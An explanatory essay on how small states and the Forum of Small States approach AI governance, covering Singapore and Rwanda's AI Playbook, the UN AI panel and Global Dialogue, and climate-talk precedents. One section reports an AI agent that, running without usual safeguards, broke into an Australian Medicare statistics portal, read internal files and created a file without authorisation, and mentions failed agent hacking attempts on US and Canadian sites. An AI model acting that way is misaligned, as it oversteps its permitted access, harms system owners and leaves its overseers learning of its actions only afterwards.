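# Small states in AI diplomacy and the precedent of the small island states in the climate talks

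## Which states count as small, and why does frontier AI concern them?

Small states are countries with small populations. By the broadest definition in use, they make up more than half of the members of the United Nations. Most have few diplomats and little say over the technologies that larger countries develop, including artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Small states have still begun to coordinate on AI, mainly through the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations for which Singapore and Rwanda compiled an AI Playbook.

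The small island states offer a precedent for weak states taking on a problem that others cause. They emit very little, but since 1990 they have negotiated together in the United Nations climate talks and have won wording that larger states resisted. Whether small states could do something similar with AI depends on whether that means getting a hearing from stronger parties or changing what those parties do. Diplomats often blur the two, but a government can achieve the first without the second.

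### Where the line falls

The World Bank sets its threshold for small states at 1.5 million people. Its *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024) lists 40 countries below that threshold, including Estonia, Fiji and Tuvalu. The Bank also runs the Small States Forum, which is separate from the Forum of Small States at the United Nations. The Bank's forum has 50 members because it also admits ten larger countries, including Botswana, Jamaica and Qatar. In its *Small States Update*, the Bank announced that "small states" in lower case would from then on mean all 50. The list of 40 can also change without any change in the countries themselves. When the Bank revised its population estimates, Bahrain dropped off the list and Trinidad and Tobago was added.

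The Forum of Small States has a much higher ceiling of 10 million people and never asks a member to leave for outgrowing it, according to Shanmugam (2012) in *Introductory Remarks*, a speech he gave as Singapore's foreign minister. Rwanda and Zambia are members today, though each has well over 10 million people. The Forum now includes 108 of the 193 United Nations members, according to *Small States* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Norway and the United Arab Emirates are members, as is Nauru, which has about 12,000 people.

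Small island developing states, or SIDS, are grouped more by vulnerability than by size. The United Nations recognised them as a special case at its 1992 Rio conference, and its *About Small Island Developing States* counts 39 states, plus 18 territories and other associate members of its regional commissions. Together they have about 65 million people, slightly less than 1% of the world's population. The group includes Belize, Guyana and Suriname, which are low-lying coastal countries rather than islands; Cuba and Haiti, which are not small by the Bank's measure; and Singapore, which is rich. UNCTAD's *What makes a SIDS a SIDS* says that there is no agreed definition and that different bodies count anywhere from 18 to 58 SIDS.

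The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) lists 39 countries in its *Member States*, the same 39 as in the *List of SIDS* kept by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. AOSIS members negotiate as a bloc, agreeing on a position in advance and speaking through common representatives. Shanmugam said explicitly that the Forum of Small States, by contrast, takes no common negotiating positions and that its members need only attend and take part in the discussion.

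The memberships overlap a good deal. The Singapore Cooperation Programme's *“FOSS for Good” Technical Assistance Package* lists all the Forum's members as of about 2022, including 32 of the 39 AOSIS states. Two of the other seven, the Cook Islands and Niue, are not members of the United Nations.

| State | Under 1.5 million people | SIDS and AOSIS | Forum of Small States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | Yes | Yes | Yes |
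| Tuvalu | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iceland | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cuba | No | Yes | No |
| Rwanda | No | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | No | No | Yes |

Of the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, 76 do not belong to the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). A tactic that works for Switzerland, which hosts global banks and drug companies, may be useless to Fiji, which has no comparable industries, and vice versa.

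### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, code and images, so that one model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may now run on a laptop. Training a frontier model takes data centres full of specialised chips and costs more than most small states could spend. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train frontier models in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the leading developers in China.

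Developers increasingly run these models as agents. An agent receives a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a long series of steps without a person approving each one. This autonomy is usually intended, but it means the developer may learn what the agent did only afterwards.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from an accident in a system that many people depend on. It could also come from a loss of human control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. Researchers disagree widely about how likely these harms are, especially those from loss of control.

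A small state could face these risks without building or even buying frontier AI. An engineered pathogen would cross borders as other pathogens do, and the effects of less dramatic failures could spread too. The United Nations describes the SIDS as dependent on foreign markets for many goods, short of institutional capacity and very exposed to outside shocks. If an AI failure shut down a foreign port, payments network or cloud provider, an island that relied on it could lose food imports or banking even if every machine on the island still worked.

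### An agent on an Australian server

In 2026 AI agents entered computer systems abroad without authorisation. The best-documented case comes from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files,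 and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, from a review of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs the portal opened the email about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, three months after it happened.

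The breach was not a catastrophe. The agency rated the impact as low. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called it "relatively minor". OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that the portal contained private information, which is hard to reconcile with the government's description of it as non-sensitive. Neither account says the agent opened a patient's record.

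The case matters for small states because even Australia, with some 27 million people, a signals intelligence agency and an AI safety institute, depended on the developer to tell it what had happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A ministry in Vanuatu would probably have depended on the developer too.

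Australia's size did help it get OpenAI's attention. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to reporters in New York, where he was attending the General Assembly, and his government took its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. Within two weeks Kwon had flown to Sydney to apologise and promise immediate notification in future, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted that Altman had declined to appear. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, most of them presumably by email rather than in person.

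Some attempts to hack other governments have failed. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reported attempts on official websites in both countries. These incidents show that a developer's mistake can affect a country that had no part in building, testing or supervising the system, though none of them proves that a catastrophe is coming.

### What scholars think small states can do

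International relations theory long treated small states mainly as objects of other countries' policy. Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, examined that view in "Lilliputians' Dilemmas", a 1969 review essay on four books about small powers and alliances. He proposed classifying states by how much their leaders believe they can affect the international system, rather than by the size of their populations or armies. Some states cannot hope to affect the system alone but can do so through an alliance, a small group or an international organisation. Below them are states that can act only in groups so large that each member has little influence, and larger powers may dominate even those groups.

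Keohane used this to explain why small states are so attached to international organisations. A small state has little chance of forcing a great power to do anything, but in an organisation it can join others in promoting attitudes and rules under which great powers leave small states alone. His scheme also suggests that a group of 108 members is hard to ignore in a vote, but that any one member's concerns can be overlooked within it.

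Later scholars studied how small states negotiate in practice. Diana Panke looked at negotiations in the European Union and in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote whatever its size. Despite this formal equality, small states struggle to staff negotiations. For every agenda item, someone in the capital has to read the draft and write instructions, and someone has to sit in the room. A mission with five diplomats cannot cover as much as one with a hundred, so small states often take no active part. Panke found that they do better when they pick a few issues and drop the rest, share the work with a regional group, and rely on good arguments, since they have little to trade or threaten with. Baldur Thorhallsson, who began with small members of the European Union, similarly found that they concentrate on the sectors that matter most at home. He also saw some advantages in smallness,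 because officials who know each other can settle a position quickly and negotiators have more freedom to adapt it in the room.

Thorhallsson and Panke agree that being small is a handicap which good organisation can reduce. But most of their evidence comes from institutions where small states already have a seat and a vote. No foreign government has a seat or a vote when a company decides to train a more powerful model. Their work is therefore a reasonable guide to how a small state might shape a United Nations resolution on AI, but a much weaker guide to whether OpenAI or DeepSeek would act differently afterwards.

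### Four levels of influence

Influence can mean being heard, setting the agenda, changing an agreed text, or changing conduct. It helps to separate these because evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. There are examples of each in fields far from climate and AI.

In 2009 Singapore brought 30 small and medium-sized countries together in the Global Governance Group because the G20, the club of the largest economies, was making decisions that affected everyone else. Singapore's foreign ministry reports that the group's ministers meet every year with the past, present and incoming presidencies of the G20. These meetings give the group a real hearing, but they don't oblige the G20 to do anything.

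Setting the agenda means getting others to negotiate about something they would otherwise have left alone. Malta did this in 1967, three years after independence. Its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the UN General Assembly to consider who owned the deep seabed, and argued that the seabed should be the common heritage of mankind. The Assembly set up a committee on the question within weeks, and the question was later taken up in the negotiation that produced the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.

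A state changes an agreed text when other states adopt a version that includes its wording. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, led the campaign for a 2022 resolution that requires the General Assembly to hold a debate whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. It now holds the debates as required, and the permanent members still cast vetoes.

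Changing conduct is harder, and the word leverage fits only here. In 1975 Iceland, then a country of some 220,000 people, claimed the fishing grounds out to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers, which had fished there for generations. Iceland's coast guard cut the trawlers' nets, and its government broke off diplomatic relations and threatened to close the base at Keflavík, which NATO used to track Soviet submarines and Britain's allies badly wanted to keep. In June 1976 Britain accepted a small quota of trawlers for six months, after which its fleet had to leave. The threat to the base explains only part of this outcome, because many countries were by then moving towards 200-mile zones and Britain's legal position was weakening.

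## What do the Forum of Small States and its AI Playbook do?

Singapore set up the Forum of Small States in 1992 so that its members, who hold more than half the votes in the General Assembly, would make better use of them. Iceland could threaten to close a base that Britain's allies needed, but the Forum has nothing like that to bargain with.

### A club that began with elections

Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the United Nations, was there when the Forum began. In an interview with PassBlue, *Small Countries Are Crucial for the UN's Long-Term Survival* (2024), he explained that smaller countries often struggled against larger ones in elections to the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and other UN bodies, but there were enough of them to win if they backed each other's candidates. Chew Tai Soo, then Singapore's ambassador, took the initiative in founding the Forum,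 according to Asia News Network's *New book edited by Tommy Koh* (2022), and Barbados and Cabo Verde joined as co-founders.

The Forum began with 16 countries. Shanmugam told its first conference that it had 105 by October 2012 (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2012), and it has grown by only three since. Singapore has chaired it throughout. Members meet several times a year in New York, and the Forum has chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London, where other UN agencies have their headquarters. The Geneva chapter matters most for AI because the ITU is there.

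Singapore's leaders like to cite the offices that Forum members hold. Shanmugam noted in 2012 that the president of the General Assembly came from a member state, as had the ten presidents before him, and he gave the Forum some of the credit. Lee (2019), in *Welcome remarks by PM Lee Hsien Loong*, said that members chaired five of the Assembly's six main committees. These figures are a little less impressive than they sound, because the presidency rotates among regions, the five permanent members of the Security Council by custom do not hold it, and more than half of all UN members belong to the Forum. Still, a chair decides when to call a break and whose compromise to circulate, and a country with five diplomats rarely has that much influence otherwise.

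### Speaking together without voting together

PassBlue described the Forum as neither a voting bloc nor a decision-making body, and Shanmugam said it takes no common negotiating positions. Members come closest to voting as a group when they back each other in elections, but the Assembly elects by secret ballot, so outsiders can't tell how often members keep their promises to support each other.

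Some members of the Forum have agreed on common texts, including texts meant to influence a negotiation. In 2023, 55 members formed the Small States Group to push for middle-ground positions on the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on reforming international cooperation that UN members were drafting for a summit in September 2024. The group made a joint statement in December 2023 and sent written comments on the pact's first draft the following February, according to *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024), a report for the International Peace Institute that Singapore helped to organise.

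Even then they did not negotiate as a bloc. Gafoor told PassBlue that the Small States Group was "still not a negotiating group", because each member also belonged to another group that does. Singapore belongs to the Group of 77, the main group of developing countries, while Finland, Denmark and Sweden coordinate with the rest of the European Union. In a debate over a paragraph on development finance, Finland would probably have to defend the EU's position against Singapore's group, even if the two countries had made a joint statement the week before.

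The group has continued since the summit, and countries choose whether to join each statement. In July 2025 the Small States Group (2025) spoke for 43 countries on how the UN should review the Pact in 2028. It wanted the review to focus on the most urgent commitments, and it urged UN agencies not to duplicate each other's work. The statement did not mention AI, although one annex to the Pact, the Global Digital Compact, deals with AI governance. In September the group spoke for about 50 countries on how the UN carries out the tasks member states give it.

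Gafoor makes the larger claim that small states helped bring about the summit itself. A group of them put forward a resolution welcoming *Our Common Agenda*, a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, and proposing to build on it. This counts as setting the agenda, though in rather favourable conditions, because Guterres had already suggested a Summit of the Future in that report. The resolution also came from some small countries rather than from a decision of the Forum.

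### What members get from it

The Forum is valuable to most members because it gives them information. Gafoor said the biggest challenge for small states in New York was time, since they have too few diplomats to cover the UN's many meetings. At the Forum they can compare notes on what is coming up and meet people a small mission might not easily reach alone, such as the Secretary-General, who comes to hear their concerns. The Forum also keeps close ties with the president of the General Assembly. Its members have argued for giving that office more money and staff, because a president from a poor country can't bring a large team from home.

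Since 2015, Singapore has invited ambassadors from the cities with Forum chapters on study visits, and by 2025 it had hosted 147 of them from 85 countries, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It also offers training through a technical assistance package called "FOSS for Good", in which officials from member states compare how they have handled problems such as recovery from COVID-19. The package ran in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and Singapore renewed it for 2025 and 2026.

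Digital training for Forum members began well before the current interest in AI. *Singapore and DiploFoundation partner to unlock the potential of Digital Diplomacy* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2018) described a workshop for members on using digital tools in reporting, negotiating and networking. DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats from small and developing countries, taught the workshop.

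Singapore pays for much of this and presumably benefits from it, since officials in dozens of capitals have learned how it runs its government and know whom to call there. That doesn't make the help less useful to its recipients. But the Forum depends heavily on Singapore's money and attention, so it would struggle to make progress on a subject that Singapore preferred to handle elsewhere.

### Digital FOSS

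Singapore added a digital branch, Digital FOSS, to the Forum in October 2022. Lew Chuen Hong, then head of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched it in Geneva at a reception for the Forum's 30th anniversary, according to IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)*. IMDA regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries. Digital FOSS is mainly for the officials who run digital policy at home, while the Forum in New York is for diplomats.

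Gafoor gave PassBlue a practical reason for it. Small countries can all be well aware of AI, he said, but someone has to advise the government on what to do about it, and someone has to decide what to say at the UN. He also raised the more political question of whether small states should let big technology companies, all in one country, decide what is good for the world. Digital FOSS has worked mostly on the practical side.

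Its regular activities are two one-week programmes, both started in 2023. The Fellowship Programme is for senior officials and for ambassadors and senior diplomats at the UN, and the Executive Programme is for mid-level officials. Participants have covered topics such as moving data across borders while protecting it. By September 2024, more than 25 countries had taken part, about a quarter of the Forum.

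Singapore also works with the ITU on training. ITU's *Empowering Small States* offers up to 30 senior regulators a course with free flights, accommodation and meals. eTrade for all's *Empowering Small States* (2024) advertised a session that November with 25 places. Even if every participant came from a different country, fewer than one in four of the Forum's other members could have sent someone. The ITU describes a similar course as sharing Singapore's own approaches to policy, regulation and economic development. A visiting regulator would therefore learn a good deal about how one very rich city state works, and would have to work out which parts could be used at home.

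The most political meeting took place on 30 May 2024, at a technology conference in Singapore. Ministers, ambassadors and senior officials met privately, and the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, who chaired the meeting, published a summary. According to the *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024), participants thought AI governance needed a global approach involving companies and researchers as well as governments. They wanted suitable regulations, common standards and science-based testing tools. They also agreed that the Global Digital Compact, which the UN was then negotiating, should address the problems small states share.

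A chair's summary is weaker than an agreed declaration because the chair writes it and no other government has to defend its wording afterwards. Teo's contains nothing that a larger state would have found hard to accept, but it shows that the members wanted to affect a UN text. Two of the Forum's members, Sweden and Zambia, could do so more directly because they co-facilitated the Compact's negotiations, as Lupel and colleagues note. The General Assembly's president, who appoints facilitators, gave them that role as individual states.

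Digital FOSS has left few public traces since 2024. As of September 2025, IMDA's page for it showed no event later than the May 2024 dialogue. In February 2026, Teo gave a small state's view of AI at a UN panel and mentioned the Forum and its 108 members, but not Digital FOSS or the Playbook (Teo, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, 2026). Three months later, at a UN event on digital government in small islands, Singapore's mission in New York promised tools and training through the UN Development Programme (UNDP), again without mentioning Digital FOSS (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Opening Remarks at Launch of UNDP Strategic Issues Brief*, 2026).

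The training may have continued without publicity, and the renewed assistance package suggests that Singapore is still interested in the Forum. But there is little sign in any of this that the group is working towards a position on AI.

### How Singapore and Rwanda made the Playbook

The Playbook is Digital FOSS's main output. Singapore asked all the members what difficulties they faced with AI and what help they wanted, then worked with Rwanda to compile the answers and national examples. The two countries published IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) on 22 September 2024 and presented it at the Summit of the Future in New York. allAfrica called it the first of its kind in the world.

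Members reported four main difficulties. They lacked funding and other resources. Their domestic markets were small, so companies couldn't spread costs over many customers, and the countries had little say in how AI developed internationally. They had trouble getting data, both at home and from abroad. They also had too few people who could build AI systems or advise ministers about them.

Members also asked for strategies to spread AI through the economy, especially among small companies, and for ways to deal with its effects on society. They wanted to share principles, frameworks and tools for governance and safety, and to discuss different approaches to regulation. Their interest in safety was mostly about using AI safely in their own countries.

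In May 2024 Teo's summary called the project an "AI Governance Playbook" that would deal with the secure design, development, evaluation and use of AI systems. By September the name was just "AI Playbook." The change may only have been meant to shorten the title, but the new one suits the contents better, since only one of the four chapters is mainly about governance.

In the AI Playbook, Singapore and Rwanda, which compiled it, thank 24 countries, the ITU and UNDP for feedback and contributions. The countries range from Bhutan, Lesotho and Libya to Denmark and Switzerland, and include six members of AOSIS: Fiji, Mauritius, Papua New Guinea, Suriname, Timor-Leste, and Trinidad and Tobago. Together with Singapore and Rwanda, they make up 26 of the Forum's 108 members. Some feature in the text much more than others. The Playbook describes Estonia's training programmes in detail, while Fiji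 is represented by two approving sentences from its ambassador in Geneva.

### Four chapters and their cases

Each chapter consists of short pieces of advice under headings such as "Access to high quality data", with boxes in which countries describe their own programmes. The 14 boxes come from ten countries.

| Chapter | Main subjects | Countries with a case |
|---|---|---|
| Laying Key Building Blocks | Skills, computing power, data | Denmark, Estonia, Rwanda, Singapore, Switzerland |
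| Driving AI Development and Use | Priority industries, small companies, public services | Finland, Mauritius, Rwanda |
| Fostering a Trusted Environment | Risk frameworks, testing, existing law, public education | Malta, New Zealand, Singapore |
| Forging Global Partnerships and Cooperation | Shared training, international organisations | Slovakia |

Eight of these ten countries are rich. This was probably hard to avoid, because only countries that already had AI programmes could describe them, but it limits what the poorer members can copy. Estonia trains 10% of its public employees each year and wants its whole public sector to use AI by 2030. Singapore reports having trained 243,000 people in technology skills, more than twice the population of Tonga.

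The first chapter covers what a country needs before it can build or use AI, and Switzerland's case is about computing power. The Swiss foreign ministry, the country's two federal technology institutes and foreign partners launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in January 2024, and it was due to be fully operational by early 2025. The partners pool supercomputers, data, software and expertise for research that serves development goals. Researchers who use the network must publish their results and be open about their models and training data. A university in Lesotho could in principle use ICAIN to train a speech model for Sesotho without buying its own chips. Such projects could ease the shortage of computing power for research, but they would give Lesotho no say over frontier models, which companies train in data centres that they own or rent.

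The Playbook's second chapter is about using AI. Rwanda has roughly one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so nurses in a call centre have to decide who needs care first. A chatbot gives the nurse questions to ask the caller and uses the answers to help identify critical cases. Rwanda adapted its rules for this from a framework that the World Economic Forum and its partners drew up in 2020. According to the Playbook, the system makes nurses more productive and shortens response times, but it gives no figures for either claim. It also doesn't report how often the chatbot misses an urgent case, which a health minister elsewhere would surely want to know before buying a similar system.

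Finland's case in the same chapter is more about dependence on foreign companies. Its government tested whether generative AI could speed up the drafting of laws, using an EU data law as test material. It wanted more autonomy as well as faster drafting, so it allowed only Finnish language models. Few members of the Forum have their own models.

The third chapter includes Singapore's testing tools. AI Verify is for older kinds of AI, such as a system that scores loan applications. It combines technical tests with checks on whether the company has followed good practice in areas such as transparency. Project Moonshot is for generative AI. It offers benchmarks, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke the model into behaving badly. Both tools are open source, so a ministry in Suriname could download them for free and test a chatbot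 before putting it on a public website.

This is probably the most useful part of the Playbook for safety, because a small government can act on it alone. A company that wants a government's contract has a reason to fix the problems the tests reveal. However, the government tests a finished product. It can decline to use a model that fails, but the developer can keep training it and selling it elsewhere. The tests also don't cover an agent that enters a ministry's server from outside, as in Australia.

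The fourth chapter covers working with others and includes the document's best example of influence, Slovakia. In 2019 Slovakia presided over the adoption of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Those principles influenced the ones that the G20 adopted the same year. Slovakia also chaired the working group that updated the OECD principles in 2024. Both the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI draw on the OECD's work.

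Slovakia was closely involved in an important text. It's harder to say how much Slovakia shaped the content, because a chair can bring others to agreement without changing the substance much. The OECD principles are also not binding. Most small states can't follow this route. None of the 39 members of AOSIS belongs to the OECD, and Slovakia also had a vote on the AI Act as an EU member. Fiji could learn from Slovakia how to chair a working group, but it would first need to be included in the talks.

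### What the Playbook leaves out

The risks in the Playbook are mostly those of everyday AI use. Some lie in the model itself, such as bias, toxic output and hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact. Others come from how people use AI, such as misinformation and cyber-attacks. The Playbook also warns about scams, leaks of personal data, data centres' use of electricity and water, and the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't.

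The Playbook does not discuss catastrophic risk. It never uses the words "catastrophic" or "frontier", and it does not mention biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. It mentions alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, only once, in a list of the nine parts of Singapore's framework for generative AI. The same list includes independent testing and the reporting of incidents after a system is in use. Australia needed incident reporting in June 2026, but the Playbook does not explain how it would work or how a small state might get a foreign developer to report.

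The AI Playbook also doesn't name OpenAI, Google or any other frontier AI company, nor does it name the United States or China. It presents large technology firms mainly as potential helpers, which could, for instance, support trial environments where small companies can experiment with AI. One passage raises the question of how those along the development chain can be accountable to users, but leaves the answer to each government. The "call to action" at the end is for the members of Digital FOSS to learn from one another's examples and send in more.

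The Playbook's compilers almost certainly knew about the larger risks. Singapore, Rwanda and Switzerland had all signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Singapore has also addressed these risks elsewhere, including in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. The Playbook probably focuses on adopting AI because members had asked for help with that.

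That choice is defensible. A ministry with three people working on digital policy has to deal with scams and badly designed chatbots now, and it can do more about those than about how OpenAI trains its models. A document full of warnings about pandemics and runaway AI agents might have frightened officials without giving them anything they could act on.

But a joint document could have added more on frontier AI, where no small state can get far alone, than on training or crop monitoring. An official who wants to copy Estonia's training courses can write to Estonia. Some of the preparation for frontier AI is also ordinary. The Playbook recommends commercial cloud services for non-sensitive uses because they are flexible and cheap, but it gives no advice on what to do when one fails. Members could have agreed to warn each other of incidents, or kept a shared list of whom to call at each developer,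 without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

### A seed, two years on

Singapore and Rwanda called the Playbook an initial "seed" for discussion and a living document that they aimed to update periodically. They also wrote that small states could work together through Digital FOSS to amplify their collective voice and shape what happens with AI. They never presented the Playbook as a policy on AI risk, so it seems fair to judge it by the aims they did state.

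The Playbook works well enough as a collection of examples. An official newly responsible for AI policy in Lesotho could read it in an afternoon and find several ideas, along with the names of the ministries to ask about them. But two years later, Singapore and Rwanda appear not to have published an updated edition, and newer examples have come from outside the Forum. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), for instance, draws on workshops and visits in eleven countries and territories to describe how they use AI and what goes wrong.

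Small states have been even slower to speak collectively on AI. The Playbook came out on the day the UN adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, too late to affect the wording of either. The Small States Group issues common texts and could have taken up AI afterwards, but its statements of May, July and September 2025 were about reforming the UN. CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, called for a compact with technology companies in which small states would have a say. He does not chair a bloc that could tell those companies what its 108 members want.

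## What do small states ask for in the international talks on AI?

In the international talks on AI, small states have mostly asked for help with using AI, and few have asked for limits on the companies that build it. They take part individually, and several have held important posts. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the General Assembly resolution that created two UN bodies on AI in August 2025: a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 47,000 people, will help chair the next.

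### Forty scientists

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they report once a year on what existing research shows about AI's opportunities and risks. The reports cover only civilian AI and should be useful to policymakers without prescribing policy. IISD summarized the first report, from July 2026, as a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

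Governments can put their views to the Panel's co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives them no power to approve or amend a report. This makes it harder for the United States or China to weaken an awkward finding, and it also means a small state can't negotiate a sentence into the text.

The Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates to the Assembly after an open call. He had to weigh expertise, geography, gender and countries' levels of technological development. He could pick no more than two people of any nationality, but no seats were set aside for small states.

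Eight of the Panel's 40 members are nationals of countries in the Forum of Small States, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*: Austria, Cabo Verde, Finland, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. That is a fifth of the Panel, which is less than the Forum's 56% share of UN membership but far more than its share of the world's population. Three Panel members come from AOSIS states, and none come from the Pacific islands. Four work for large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce).

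These scientists often work outside their home countries. The members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton, the Finnish member runs a research centre at Cambridge, and Alvitta Ottley, from Saint Kitts and Nevis, is a professor in St. Louis, Missouri. Her government can presumably contact her, but it can't tell her what to write.

### The vote on the Panel

The United States did not block the resolution creating the Panel, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in 2025. But when the Assembly came to appoint the members on 12 February 2026, the American representative demanded a recorded vote. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the organisation should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

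The General Assembly appointed an artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 countries did not vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the Forum of Small States, but the UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from either.

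Two other Forum members spoke that day for much larger groups. Uruguay regretted the vote on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, and Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the Panel. Such statements are compromises among dozens of governments, though they can make the small state that reads them out sound influential.

The vote is good evidence that a majority can set up a body over the objections of the country with the most frontier developers. It put 40 scientists to work, but it did not require the United States or any company to do anything differently.

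### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In his opening speech, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. But only 163 countries sent delegations, so at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent none.

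The cost of travel may have kept some away. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. The resolution relies on voluntary donations to help delegates from developing countries attend. They also count 118 countries that had no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance, and a seat in Geneva was a real gain for those countries.

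The Dialogue's two co-chairs choose the topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments don't negotiate or vote on the summary, and the Dialogue makes no decisions. Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University, proposed that it lead to a global roadmap with annexes that governments would negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. They also warned against spending the two days on scripted national statements. On the second afternoon, ministers were still working through the previous day's list of speakers, at a few minutes each.

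Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking their risks. The co-chairs' summary is milder. It finds four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity.
- Wide gaps in infrastructure, data and skills affect who can benefit.
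- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

OpenAI could agree with all four without changing a training run.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could matter more. On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Unlike their predecessors, they have to hold consultations where governments try to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for governing AI. These will feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, which is due in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027.

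The Assembly's review of the Panel and the Dialogue is the best chance so far for a small island state to affect an agreed text on AI. Mutryce Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, will help decide whom to consult and which compromises to try. She will also have to look impartial, which makes it awkward to push for anything the islands in particular want. The United States has called the whole exercise an overreach and may not want to agree to much. The Assembly can also use the review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

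### Meetings by invitation

Governments have also discussed AI outside the UN, at a series of summits whose hosts decide whom to invite. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was about the risks of frontier AI. Ireland, Rwanda, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were the only members of the Forum of Small States to sign its declaration. Singapore was the only signatory from AOSIS.

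In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised to set out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do to stay below it. The promises were voluntary, but they at least concerned what developers do. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration there, and Singapore was the only Forum member to sign.

Later summits were broader in both attendance and subject. Paris, in February 2025, gave more attention to investment and public benefit. A year later ministers and officials from dozens of countries met in New Delhi, where many speakers wanted cooperation to stop AI from concentrating wealth and power in a few nations, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). The hosts did more to push catastrophic risk off the agenda than the poorer countries that had joined the talks, since France and India both wanted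 to attract AI investment. Switzerland, due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, will have the same power over the programme.

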